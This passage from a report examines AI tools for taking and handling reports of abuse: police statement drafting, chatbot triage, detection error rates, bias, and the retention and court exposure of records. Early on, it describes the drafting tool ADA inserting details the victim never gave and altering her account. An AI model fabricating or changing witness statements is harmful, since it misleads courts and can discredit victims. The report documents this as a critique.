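ADA's sentences averaged 18.7 words and the officers' 26.8, which should have put ADA about 8 points ahead on readability. It scored 10 points lower instead, so its longer words must have lowered its score by about 18 points, which would take roughly 22 more syllables per hundred words. ADA also made fewer than half as many grammatical errors. But a witness statement should sound like the witness, and officers noticed words the victim had not used, such as "insidious", which a defence lawyer could ask her to define.

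The invented content was more serious. The invented details in the error log included a description of a woman's height and hair, a time for a threat, and a claim that a man had "a known history of violence". In one draft, the model wrote that "the weather was clear on the days of the incidents" and that nothing had blocked the victim's view. Police statements often cover such points, which may be why the model added them. These inventions are hard to spot because they look ordinary. The developers removed many of them over time, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected some risk to remain.

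Other changes altered the meaning. In one case, the officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, while ADA wrote that he took it and ended the call. The officer also wrote that the man put his hands around her neck after she refused him money and told him she was leaving. ADA wrote that he attempted to strangle her because he was angry that she had locked her phone. The evaluation doesn't establish which version was closer to the recording, but a court could treat the two quite differently.

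ADA used only sound, so it didn't capture bruises, tears, damage in the room or anyone standing nearby. Officers could add these afterwards or mention them aloud during the call. One officer described saying, "I can see you've got a bruise", then asking how it had happened and whether it was "from the offender". The last question is leading, and the officer could have stopped after asking how it happened. Having to describe visible details aloud may lead interviewers to supply answers.

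ADA helped some officers, including one with dyslexia, pay more attention to the victim while it took notes. But calls and paperwork together took about 18.5 minutes longer per incident with ADA, partly because officers checked its drafts. Officers short of time may skip that check, particularly once they trust the drafts.

Version 2 was ready for testing in March 2025. The university expects it to produce better results, according to its own summary, *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, but no evaluation of it appears to be public. Elsewhere, Essex Police have tested a similar tool, Draft One, only on material that officers produce themselves. The Essex Data Ethics Committee wanted further targeted testing before any use on statements from victims and witnesses (*Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2026).

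### Two cases where the first account survived

Two cases in the English Court of Appeal in 2026 show why the original words matter. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe how a police officer put a victim's interview transcript into Microsoft Copilot. He asked it for a statement about the crime's effects on her that would "make a judge or reader weep" and bring the highest sentence. The court called this deplorable but rejected this ground of the offender's appeal because the statement had not increased the sentence. The sentencing judge had relied only on a few facts that the victim had given in the interview.

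In the other case, a woman who had reported a rape used AI to prepare for cross-examination, and the judge halted the trial. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial (So, 2026, *UK trial halts over witness' AI use*). The police had recorded her evidence soon after she reported the rape, before the AI could have influenced it. The AI's suggestions were also on record, so a jury could see all of them, whereas human coaching usually happens in private.

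A chatbot has an advantage over most human interviewers if the service keeps every question with its answer. If someone later claims that the software suggested a person's answers to her, both sides can check the full exchange, which they couldn't do with only a summary.

In June, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported that police in England and Wales had paused the use of AI in court statements over concerns about accuracy. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) describes the instruction to pause as covering some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements.

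### One statement and two follow-up questions

Suppose a shop worker types this into her employer's reporting system: "My manager came into the stockroom while I was counting. He put his hand on me and I couldn't get out." The software could follow up in either of these ways:

| | Leading | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "When he grabbed you and blocked the door, did you shout for help?" | "You wrote that he put his hand on you and you couldn't get out. Please tell us what happened, starting from when he came in." |
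| Her answer | "No, I froze." | "He stood between me and the end of the shelves and put his hand on my waist. I said I had to get back to the till. He laughed and didn't move." |
| Record | "The manager grabbed her and blocked the door. She did not shout for help." | Her answer, word for word, with the question above it. |

She never wrote that he grabbed her or blocked the door. Her "no" answered only the part about shouting, but the summary records the rest as if she had confirmed it. If a camera shows the manager nowhere near the door, he can call her a liar over something the software made up. The question also implies that she should have shouted, which may make her less willing to continue.

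The neutral question produced details an investigator can use, such as where he stood and what she said to him. It also left her free to give an unexpected answer. A leading question can also distort her account in the other direction. "Could he have been reaching for something?" offers an innocent explanation that she may accept out of politeness or doubt.

The software can make the error worse by basing its next question on its own summary. If it asks, "How long did he keep hold of you?", she will have read the false detail twice. Follow-up questions should quote what she typed, never the summary.

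### Checking the record with the person who made it

The service should store the person's own words unchanged, including swearing and spelling mistakes. An early release of ADA replaced swear words with asterisks, but the exact wording of a threat may matter. Staff can add what they saw in a separate field under their own name. If the service later removes personal details from a copy, the original should stay as it was.

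Any machine summary should carry a label such as "Written by software from the answers below", and each sentence should link to the words it came from. A sentence with no source, like the one about the weather, is then easy to find. A link alone won't show that "knocked" has become "took", so staff should read the original before acting on an important detail.

These checks are worthwhile even if the error rate is low. If each sentence of a summary independently has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, a 40-sentence summary has about a one in three chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). A service can measure its own error rate by entering invented accounts and counting what the software adds, drops or changes.

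The person should see the summary beside her own words and be able to correct either. It would be better to ask her to mark anything she did not say and anything that is missing than to ask "Is this right?" A tired person may just click yes under a polished page of text, and the participant who came to remember a tattoo shows how readily people can defer to a machine that sounds confident. The system should save each correction with its date and keep the earlier version, so that nobody mistakes the software's error for a change in her story.

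## Sorting reports and handing them to a person

An accurate record helps only if someone acts on it. Most services that take reports have to sort them by urgency and type (*triage*). A service that uses software also needs a *handover*, the point at which a conversation or report passes from the software to a person. The value of both depends on what the person does next. Researchers have tested this directly for partner violence, with discouraging results.

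### When disclosure leads to a list of phone numbers

MacMillan and colleagues, who had earlier compared interviews, paper forms and computers, ran a larger trial to test whether asking about violence helps. *Screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (2009) covers 6,743 women at 26 emergency departments, family practices and women's clinics in Ontario. All filled in the same questionnaire about partner violence. One group did so before seeing the clinician, who received any positive result. The other group did so after the visit, too late for the clinician to respond.

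Both groups therefore disclosed, and the trial tested the effect of telling a professional. The researchers followed the 707 women who had reported violence in the past year. After 18 months, more than 40% of each group had dropped out. Among the remaining women, 46% of those screened had suffered violence again, compared with 53% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from a two-thirds cut in the odds of further violence to a doubling. Quality of life improved slightly more among the screened women, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the dropouts. The screened women reported no harm from the process.

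Telling the clinician did lead to more conversations. I.M. Matters (2012), a newsletter for physicians, reports that 44% of women in the screened group discussed the violence with their clinician, compared with 8% in the other group. Clinicians decided what to do with the screening result. If these percentages refer to women who had reported violence, as seems likely, more than half of those whose clinician had a positive result still left without talking about it.

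A trial in and around Chicago came closer to an automated intake system. Klevens, Kee and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Screening for Partner Violence on Women's Quality of Life*, randomly assigned 2,708 women at ten clinics to three groups. In the first, a computer with headphones asked three questions about violence and safety. A woman who answered yes to any of them watched a short video in which an advocate encouraged her to seek help, and received a printed list of hotlines, shelters and local services. The second group got the list without the questions. The third got only a general list of health and legal services. The researchers telephoned the women a year later and reached 87% of them:

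| | Questions and list | List only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quality of life (average score) | 46.8 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Mental quality of life (average score) | 48.3 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Contacted a partner violence agency | 5.2% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Violence both before and after joining the trial | 10.2% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the quality-of-life scores for all women are a weak test, because only 14.6% reported violence in the year before the trial. If the programme had raised those women's scores by 4 points, the improvement the trial was designed to detect, the average for the whole group would have risen by only about 0.6, which the trial could have missed. The 346 women who had suffered violence are a stronger test, and they did no better with screening either. About two thirds of them suffered violence again. Women in the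 screened group were almost twice as likely as the third group to contact an agency, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. Fierce Healthcare's *Screening for partner violence doesn't improve outcomes* reports that a follow-up at three years also found no benefit.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive medicine, recommends screening women of reproductive age for partner violence, although it found three trials of screening followed by brief help and none showed a benefit. Its recommendation, *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025), comes with the condition that women who screen positive need ongoing support that covers more than the violence. In one of the trials behind this condition, pregnant women received an average of 4.7 counselling sessions on their particular problems, such as depression,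 smoking or violence. Among the 306 who had reported partner violence, counselling roughly halved the odds of further violence. The evidence for such programmes comes only from women who were pregnant or had recently given birth.

A system that collects disclosures and replies with a list of phone numbers resembles the Chicago programme. Its designers should not expect better results unless they offer more help, however many people disclose to it. The private questionnaire that Lenert and colleagues tested found many more cases than the old method, but finding a case is only the first step in helping someone. An editorial quoted by MDedge also concluded from the Ontario trial that screening with "passive referrals to community services" is not an adequate response.

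These women had come to a clinic about something else, whereas someone who files a report has already decided to look for help. She may therefore make better use of a phone number, though no trial described here tests this. But she also expects more from the service than a woman who has answered three questions in a waiting room, so a list of numbers is more likely to disappoint her.

### Bobbi, a chatbot for two police forces

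In November 2025, Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched a chatbot called Bobbi on their websites. It answers questions that would otherwise go to 101, the UK police's non-emergency phone number. People cannot use it to report a crime (Police Professional, *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant*, 2025). Some disclose violence to it anyway, so the forces needed a way to detect these disclosures.

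Salesforce's *Agentic case handling speeds nonemergency response for Thames Valley Police*, a case study by the technology's supplier, describes how this works. Bobbi first asks for the person's name, contact details and problem. It answers from 91 articles the forces have approved, and it checks every message for words or phrases that suggest abuse or another serious danger. If it finds any, it opens a case marked with a yellow warning sign for staff and offers the person a live chat with a trained operator. The operator sees the whole conversation, a summary, the signs of risk and suggested next steps, so the person doesn't have to start again.

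The software alerts staff whether or not the person accepts the offer of a chat, so somebody can follow up if she closes the window. Other services could usefully copy this part of the sequence.

Salesforce's *"Bobbi" Six Months On* describes a 16-year-old boy whose father was making threats at home. He couldn't safely make a phone call, so he typed what was happening. Bobbi alerted a supervisor and offered him a live chat, and the operator sent officers to the house. A silent channel clearly helped him, though a live chat he could reach without going through Bobbi might have done the same.

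The published statistics are harder to interpret because they are inconsistent. In July 2026, Wokingham.Today reported that Bobbi handled about 200 conversations a day, about 45% of which ended without staff, and flagged an average of two cases of violence against women and girls daily. It also reported about 14,000 contacts a year, which is only about 38 a day. In October, Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) reported more than 10,000 interactions since launch, or about 30 a day, with over 75% resolved without staff. The Salesforce case study also gives 75%.

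These totals must count different things. The 14,000 may be the number of calls that Bobbi spared the staff, and the 10,000 may be out of date or come from one force. Which total is used affects how common abuse appears to be, since two flags a day is 1% of 200 daily conversations but about 5% of 38. "Resolved without staff" is also ambiguous, because none of these accounts makes clear whether it includes conversations that a frightened person abandoned.

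Neither the forces nor Salesforce appears to have published how many cases Bobbi misses. The two daily flags don't show this, because there could be two such cases a day or ten. The satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5 doesn't help either, since someone whose disclosure went unnoticed may have left without giving a rating.

Staff also miss cases. According to the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), West Yorkshire Police piloted software that searched control-room calls after they ended. It found 21% more calls with signs of hidden vulnerability than the usual process had recorded. If all the additional calls were genuine and the software also found every call already on record, the usual process had missed about one in six (21 of every 121). Some of the additional calls may have been false alarms, but the result suggests that software could provide a useful second check on conversations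 that staff have handled.

Other police forces are using AI for more than answering questions. People in Cambridgeshire can now report some non-emergency crimes by talking to an AI system (Elworthy, 2026, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*). In Colorado, an AI agent called Ashley is due to answer the Boulder police's non-emergency line (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026).

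### Sorting calls before anyone answers

In August 2026, the UK government announced a system that sorts 101 calls before they reach the queue. *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (2026) reports that about four million of the 20 million calls a year are meant for other bodies, such as local councils. An AI model matches the caller's reason for ringing to a list of likely reasons and redirects non-police matters. Fifteen forces took part in pilots.

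The system has sensible safeguards. It tells callers how it has interpreted their reason for calling, and they must accept or reject this before it transfers them. If the reason falls into a broad category, it asks more questions. It passes uncertain cases to the police, and callers can ask for a person at any time.

Asking callers to confirm catches misunderstandings, such as those caused by an accent, but not a caller who describes a dangerous situation in harmless words. The pilots diverted noise complaints, among other calls. A man who rings about shouting next door may agree that he is calling about noise, although he is hearing an assault. The additional questions could help him, but they may not help a woman whose husband is listening, who might choose a harmless reason and hope that a human call handler will notice how she sounds.

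The government says the safeguards ensure that nobody who needs the police is ever diverted by accident. No system can guarantee that, and the announcement gives no error rate. If the system wrongly diverted only one in 10,000 of the 16 million calls a year that belong with the police, 1,600 calls would go to the wrong organisation. The other organisations should therefore have a quick way to send calls back.

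### Ruth, a chatbot for when no advocate is free

People reach Bobbi and the 101 system before they reach staff, whereas the US National Domestic Violence Hotline offers its chatbot, Ruth, as a fallback when staff are unavailable. Its page *Domestic Violence Support* offers a phone call, a text or an online chat with a live advocate, and recommends Ruth for "when you're unable to reach a live advocate". It also warns visitors that someone may be monitoring their internet use, and gives them a button to leave the site quickly.

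This order suits people in danger, because they can reach someone without the software first having to detect the danger. The drawback is that a woman uses the chatbot when no human is available to correct it. In the tests described earlier, Ruth often overlooked risks such as escalation. A chatbot that stands in for staff should keep offering a way back to them, for example by telling her when an advocate becomes free or letting her book a safe time for a call.

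### Where a human reviews the alarm in Trusted Contact

OpenAI's Trusted Contact involves a different kind of handover, from ChatGPT to a friend or relative. The company introduced it in May 2026, after the lawsuits over human help that ChatGPT had allegedly promised and that never came. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it works as follows:

1. An adult user names one other adult in the ChatGPT settings.
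2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept. The feature does nothing until they do.
3. Automated monitoring looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation.
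5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It explains in general terms that self-harm came up and asks them to check in, but includes no part of the conversation.

People therefore review a case after the software flags it and before anyone outside the company hears of it. Reviewers can stop a false alarm, for example when a user was writing a novel. But in the process OpenAI describes, they see only what the software has flagged, so they can't find the cases it missed. A company that advertises human review should say which of these two errors its reviewers can correct.

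OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour, but that can be too long for someone in immediate danger, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI tells the user only that it *may* notify the contact, which is more honest than saying that help is coming. While the review is under way, ChatGPT continues to suggest crisis lines and emergency services.

The feature protects only people who set it up beforehand and have somebody suitable to name. A woman in an abusive relationship might name her partner because he is the obvious choice, or because he insists on it, and he would then learn that she had talked about harming herself. She can change or remove the contact at any time, but he may check her settings. A service for victims of abuse should send its alerts to trained staff by default, and involve a friend or relative only after asking the victim privately.

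### How many cases a good detector misses

Since real error rates are scarce, an invented example can show what to expect. Suppose a police chatbot has 200 conversations a day and 4 of them involve abuse. The software catches 90% of those 4 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 196. On an average day it flags

4 × 0.90 + 196 × 0.02 = 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5 conversations.

Just under half of the flags (3.6 of 7.5) are correct. The software also misses 0.4 cases a day, or 146 a year.

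These invented rates are generous. The Preventive Services Task Force reviewed nine questionnaires that screen for partner violence in the past year. They identified between 26% and 87% of the women who had experienced it and wrongly flagged between 3% and 20% of those who hadn't. Finding abuse in a conversation is a different task, and software can easily detect an assault that someone describes in plain words. But many people only hint at abuse, and the software can't flag what they leave out.

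The software usually gives each conversation a score, and a threshold decides which scores lead to a flag. A lower threshold catches more cases and produces more false alarms. The table shows three settings for the same invented service:

| Threshold | Abuse caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Flags that are correct | Missed cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 74% | 438 |
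| Middle | 90% | 2% | 7.5 | 48% | 146 |
| Low | 97% | 6% | 15.6 | 25% | 44 |

The low setting finds about 102 more cases a year than the middle one, but staff have to read about 29 additional flagged conversations for each extra case. At ten minutes a conversation, that is nearly five hours of work per case. This is probably worth it for a possible assault, but only if the service employs enough people. If it doesn't, the additional flags will lengthen the queue, and staff who find that three flags in four are false may start to skim the conversations and miss real cases that the software flagged.

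The share of correct flags also depends on how common abuse is among the users. On a general university enquiries page, where perhaps one conversation in 1,000 involves abuse, only one in 23 of the software's flags would be correct at the middle setting. On a domestic violence helpline, where half the conversations might involve abuse, 98% of its flags would be correct at the same setting. A supplier's accuracy figure from one service is therefore a poor guide to the software's accuracy on another.

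Failed handovers can lose almost as many people as missed detections. In the invented police service, the middle setting flags about 1,314 genuine cases a year and misses about 146. If one handover in ten fails, because no operator is free or the person leaves while waiting, another 131 people don't reach anyone, which brings the total to 277.

Staff should read every report that comes through an intake system, and the software should decide only which they read first. Software that sorts general enquiries has to leave most of them without a human reader to save any work, but everyone who submits a report expects somebody to act. If staff read every report, a sorting error delays the response, which can still be dangerous but is less so than no response. If 20 reports a day take ten minutes each, reading them all takes a little over three hours, and a service that can't manage that isn't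 ready to accept reports.

### The same story with the genders changed

An average error rate can hide a group that the software serves badly. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, looked for such differences with 475 posts from a Reddit forum on relationships. They rewrote each post so that it existed in four versions, with a man or a woman as the victim and a man or a woman as the perpetrator. Four language models then judged whether each version described partner violence. The models answered yes for the following shares of the posts:

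| Model | Woman harmed by a man | Man harmed by a woman | Man harmed by a man | Woman harmed by a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 36.3% | 40.1% |

GPT labelled stories as violence less often when a woman harmed a man than when a man harmed a woman, at a ratio of three to four. Grok's gap was a little smaller. The stories described the same events, so the difference must come from how the models treat the genders.

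All four models recognised men harmed by men at least as often as women harmed by men, so the results don't support a general claim that models overlook male victims. Male victims are at a disadvantage mainly when the perpetrator is a woman. Prama and colleagues also emphasise that Llama's rate for men harmed by women is 9.5 percentage points lower than its rate for women harmed by women, but it is only half a point lower than its rate for women harmed by men. Llama showed a much clearer bias when asked whether the perpetrator meant to exert power and control. It answered yes for 31.9% of the stories about a woman harmed by a man and 21.7% of those about a man harmed by a woman.

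No expert had labelled the posts, so the study can't show which answers were right. A low rate might mean that a model misses abuse, or that it raises fewer false alarms. Gender can also make a real difference to how dangerous a situation is, for example when one partner is much stronger. Gemini's figures need checking too, because they are identical for the two same-sex versions on all ten questions.

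The gaps between models were larger than the gaps between genders. For the most common pairing, a woman harmed by a man, Gemini answered yes about twice as often as GPT. An organisation that switches models could therefore double or halve the number of conversations it flags without changing the threshold. Prama and colleagues also let the models answer "unclear", which they didn't count as a yes. An intake system should send conversations marked "unclear" to a person instead of treating them as safe.

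### What to measure

The number of missed cases is the most important figure, and a service can find it only by checking conversations the software did not flag. Staff should read a random sample of these without knowing what the software decided. The sample has to be large because, in the invented police service at the middle setting, only about one unflagged conversation in 480 involves abuse. A sample of 500 would therefore contain about one missed case.

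If staff read a sample of 500 unflagged conversations and find no missed cases, the service could still be missing up to about 420 people a year. By a standard rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For a sample of 500 that is 0.6%, and the service has about 70,000 unflagged conversations a year. Staff can use their time better by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, as long as they also sample the rest and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Reading every conversation for the first few weeks would give a good first estimate of how many cases are missed. Even a perfect review would miss people who gave no hint of abuse, so the service should also check whether anyone it left unflagged later came to the police or a hospital because of abuse.

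Waiting time should be measured from when a person sends a message or report until a human reads it. Measuring from when the software flags a case would leave out every case it missed. An average or median can also hide the worst delays. For example, if staff read 95 reports within five minutes and the other five after a weekend, the median wait is still under five minutes. A service should publish its longest waits and count reports that nobody has read yet as still waiting.

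The service should count how many people it loses at each step of a handover. Suppose the software offers 100 people an operator, 75 accept, an operator joins 70 of those chats, and 60 of the people are still there. The 25 who declined may have been afraid of the police, and clearer information about what an operator does might help. The service needed more staff to reach the 5 whose chats no operator joined. The 10 who left may have waited too long or had to hide the screen. The service could not tell which problem to fix first from the total of 40 failures alone. The screening trials show why a completed handover is not enough to count as success. The service should therefore also ring or write to a sample of people afterwards, in a safe way they have agreed to, and ask whether they got help.

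A service should break down all of these figures by group, including gender, age and language. Bobbi, for example, answers in several languages, and an error rate measured in English doesn't show how often it makes mistakes in Polish. Small groups produce few cases, so a service may need a year of data to tell a real difference from chance. It can test for bias sooner with invented conversations, as Prama and colleagues did, by changing only the gender, age or language and checking whether the flag changes. Specialists should decide beforehand which conversations deserve a flag, so that the test measures mistakes as well as differences between groups.

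## Keeping, protecting and releasing the record

A report can stay dangerous long after the events it describes. A caseworker may need it for a few months and a court may want it years later, but an abuser or a blackmailer could use it at any time. A service therefore has to know where every copy is, who can open it and when it will be deleted.

### Where one disclosure ends up

Suppose the shop worker from the earlier example types her account into a chatbot on her own phone. Her employer rents the chatbot from a small software firm, which sends each message to a larger company's language model to get the next question. Her words may then exist in six places:

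| Place | Who can read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Her phone | Anyone who can unlock it or has put spyware on it | Until she deletes it, and longer if the phone syncs with other devices |
| The chatbot firm | Its authorised staff | As long as its contract with the employer allows |
| The model supplier | Its authorised staff | Often 30 days, or not at all under some contracts |
| Her employer | Caseworkers, investigators and IT administrators | As long as its own policy allows |
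| Backups | IT administrators | Weeks or months after the original has gone |
| A court file | The judge, both sides and often the public | Often decades |

The 30 days for the model supplier is the standard period given in OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI removes business customers' text from its logs after that time, and never logs it if they have a "zero data retention" agreement. When someone confides in ChatGPT itself, OpenAI is both the chatbot firm and the model supplier. Her chat stays in her account until she deletes it, and OpenAI then erases it within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it.

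Even a small project creates several copies of a conversation. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) describes a university interview chatbot that held each conversation in its server's memory and saved regular snapshots to Amazon's cloud storage, to protect unfinished interviews if the server restarted. The chatbot also sent the text to OpenAI, which could store it for up to 30 days. Unlike forms, most chatbots send a person's words from her phone with each message. A service that uses one can't promise that it receives nothing until she submits her report, unless the model runs on her phone.

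### When a partner can open the phone

The copy on the user's phone is often the easiest to obtain. Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* describes a Washington Post review that found a dozen court cases in two years with chatbot transcripts in the public record. Police or the opposing party in a civil case got many of the transcripts by searching the user's own device. The true number of cases is probably higher, because the review relied on public records and local news.

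An abusive partner can read a disclosure without a court order by secretly installing a surveillance app on the victim's phone. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company behind one such app, SpyFone, from the surveillance business. The commission alleged that the app secretly gave buyers live access to another person's messages, photos, web history and location, and that stalkers and abusers could use it. It also alleged that a hacker had taken data on about 2,200 people from the company's server. If a woman had such an app on her phone, her partner could read her disclosure, and so could anyone who hacked the app company, even if the service she wrote to made no mistakes.

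A service can reduce this risk by running in a web browser without an app icon, keeping no visible chat history and letting the person return with a code. General-purpose chatbots usually list past conversations by title, which is convenient for the user but lets anyone else who picks up the phone see them. A private browsing window stops the browser from saving its history, but it doesn't stop spyware that records the screen. The opening page should therefore suggest using a device the abuser can't reach. If the person has to use their own phone, deleting one entry from the browser history is less conspicuous than clearing all of it.

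### Therapy notes in the hands of a blackmailer

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy centres across Finland. In autumn 2020, a blackmailer who had stolen its database of about 33,000 patients demanded about €450,000 in bitcoin from the company and began publishing patients' records online. He then emailed patients, threatening to publish their therapy notes unless they each paid €200. In 2024, a Finnish district court sentenced a man to more than six years in prison for the crimes.

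The theft happened in 2018, about two years before the threats. Patients had no way to protect themselves in the meantime, and they couldn't change a therapy note after a leak as they could a password. Deletion only protects people whose records are deleted before a theft. Vastaamo could not have undone the harm by deleting its records in 2019, because the thief already had a copy.

A service can limit how many people a theft exposes by deleting reports sooner. If it receives 200 reports a year and keeps each for seven years, it holds about 1,400 at any time. If it keeps them for six months, it holds about 100. A service that must keep reports for longer can store names and contact details in a separate system with its own password and encryption key. A thief who breaks into only one system then gets less, although the report itself may still reveal who made it.

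### Chats that a court ordered OpenAI to keep

Courts can also override a company's promise to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve all ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, because the logs might contain evidence. According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses that used its models without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

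The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September 2025. But OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed.

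A woman who deleted a chat about her husband in June 2025 would have had good reason to think it would be gone by the end of July. In October, OpenAI was still storing deleted chats from April to September, though only a small legal and security team could access them. As far as is known, nobody had broken into the system or read her chat, but the decision about whether to keep it had passed from her to the parties in an unrelated lawsuit.

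The publishers also wanted to read users' conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts their first demand at 1.4 billion, though the court eventually ordered 20 million. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision to reject this offer and order the full sample. OpenAI handed over the sample after a process meant to remove or mask personal details, with controls on what the publishers could copy.

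OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If it had drawn the sample of 20 million at random from 20 billion logs, each log would have had a one in 1,000 chance of inclusion. A person with 300 conversations would then have had about a one in four chance of having at least one included (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). The publishers' lawyers are unlikely to look for accounts of abuse, but people who were told their chats were private did not agree to share them with those lawyers.

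In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They allege that the company hid and destroyed evidence, including by deleting ChatGPT logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). No ruling on the request appears to be public. Within about a year, OpenAI had to defend itself for keeping chats that users had deleted and for allegedly deleting chats that it should have kept.

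The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, gives European investigators a faster route to such records. Judicial authorities can order a service provider in another member state to hand over data without first going through that country's authorities. Israel Hayom (2026) describes this as direct access to chatbot logs, which is misleading because the authorities can't look inside a company's systems.

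### Which chats a court can read

US law keeps some communications out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit. In 2026, judges disagreed about how this doctrine applies to chatbots.

In *United States v. Heppner*, FBI agents searched a defendant's home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. He had written them after receiving a grand jury subpoena. According to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held in February that neither rule protected the documents. He noted that nobody had found an earlier case on the question.

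Other courts have been more protective. Mondaq's *AI on Trial* reports that the court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* called AI programs "tools, not persons", so a litigant without a lawyer had not given any material to an opponent by typing it into ChatGPT. *Morgan v. V2X* also protected such chats. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* reports that *Tym v. Cerno* adopted the same reasoning "at this time and for this case only". In June, a Texas judge privately read the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman who was not a lawyer and protected most of them, according to Nelson Mullins' *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*.

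These rulings offer little to most people who confide in a chatbot, because the users they protected were working on a legal dispute. A woman who asks ChatGPT whether what her boyfriend did counts as rape, months before she thinks of going to court, is not preparing for a lawsuit. If she later fights him over custody of their child, his lawyer may ask for her chats. None of the rulings gives chatbot users the confidentiality that patients have with a therapist.

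The people exposed can include children and people who have done nothing wrong. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenage boy who asked ChatGPT to explain something his father had said about a million-dollar settlement. That question and other intimate conversations ended up in court filings, which identify him only by his initials.

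The *Morgan* court also set conditions for putting confidential case material into an AI service. The contract must forbid the provider to train models on the material or pass it to others, and users must be able to have the material deleted. An employer could ask the same of the supplier of its reporting chatbot.

### Interviews traced back to people

Organisations sometimes publish or share reports after removing names, for research or to show how well a service works. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about AI use, conducted by its Anthropic Interviewer software, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and linked six of those to specific publications.

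That is a quarter of the interviews tested and about 5% of all those with scientists. A publication with several authors only narrows the search, but some of the six were theses, which have one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li notes that in several cases no single answer identified the person. The software's follow-up questions had drawn out details that together identified the project. Such questions also make an account of harassment more useful to an investigator.

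Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which a participant could easily have understood as a promise of anonymity. By 8 January, Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description but taken no further action.

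Later work suggests that scientists were at greater risk of being identified than most. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up to repeated checks. They also cite another team that identified nine of 33 scientists. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so these figures could be too high or too low.

To get around this, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best AI systems named the right person in almost half of the interviews. Masking the names of people, places and organisations often failed to prevent this. In a sample of interviews that the systems could identify before masking, at least one system still named the right person in 85% after masking. These people had all promoted themselves online, so the rate for ordinary workers should be much lower.

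Readers who already know a victim of harassment pose a greater risk to her anonymity than strangers running searches, because she has usually published nothing that a search could match. If only two women worked in the stockroom on the night of a stocktake, an account without names still leaves two candidates, and the manager knows which of them he touched. A service that wants to publish anything should therefore publish totals or invented examples rather than edited reports, which it can't recall once others have downloaded them.

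### Letting people edit before they submit

Interviews by Cao and colleagues suggested that people often tell a chatbot more than necessary, especially if it seems to understand them. One remedy is to let people review the conversation before anyone else reads it.

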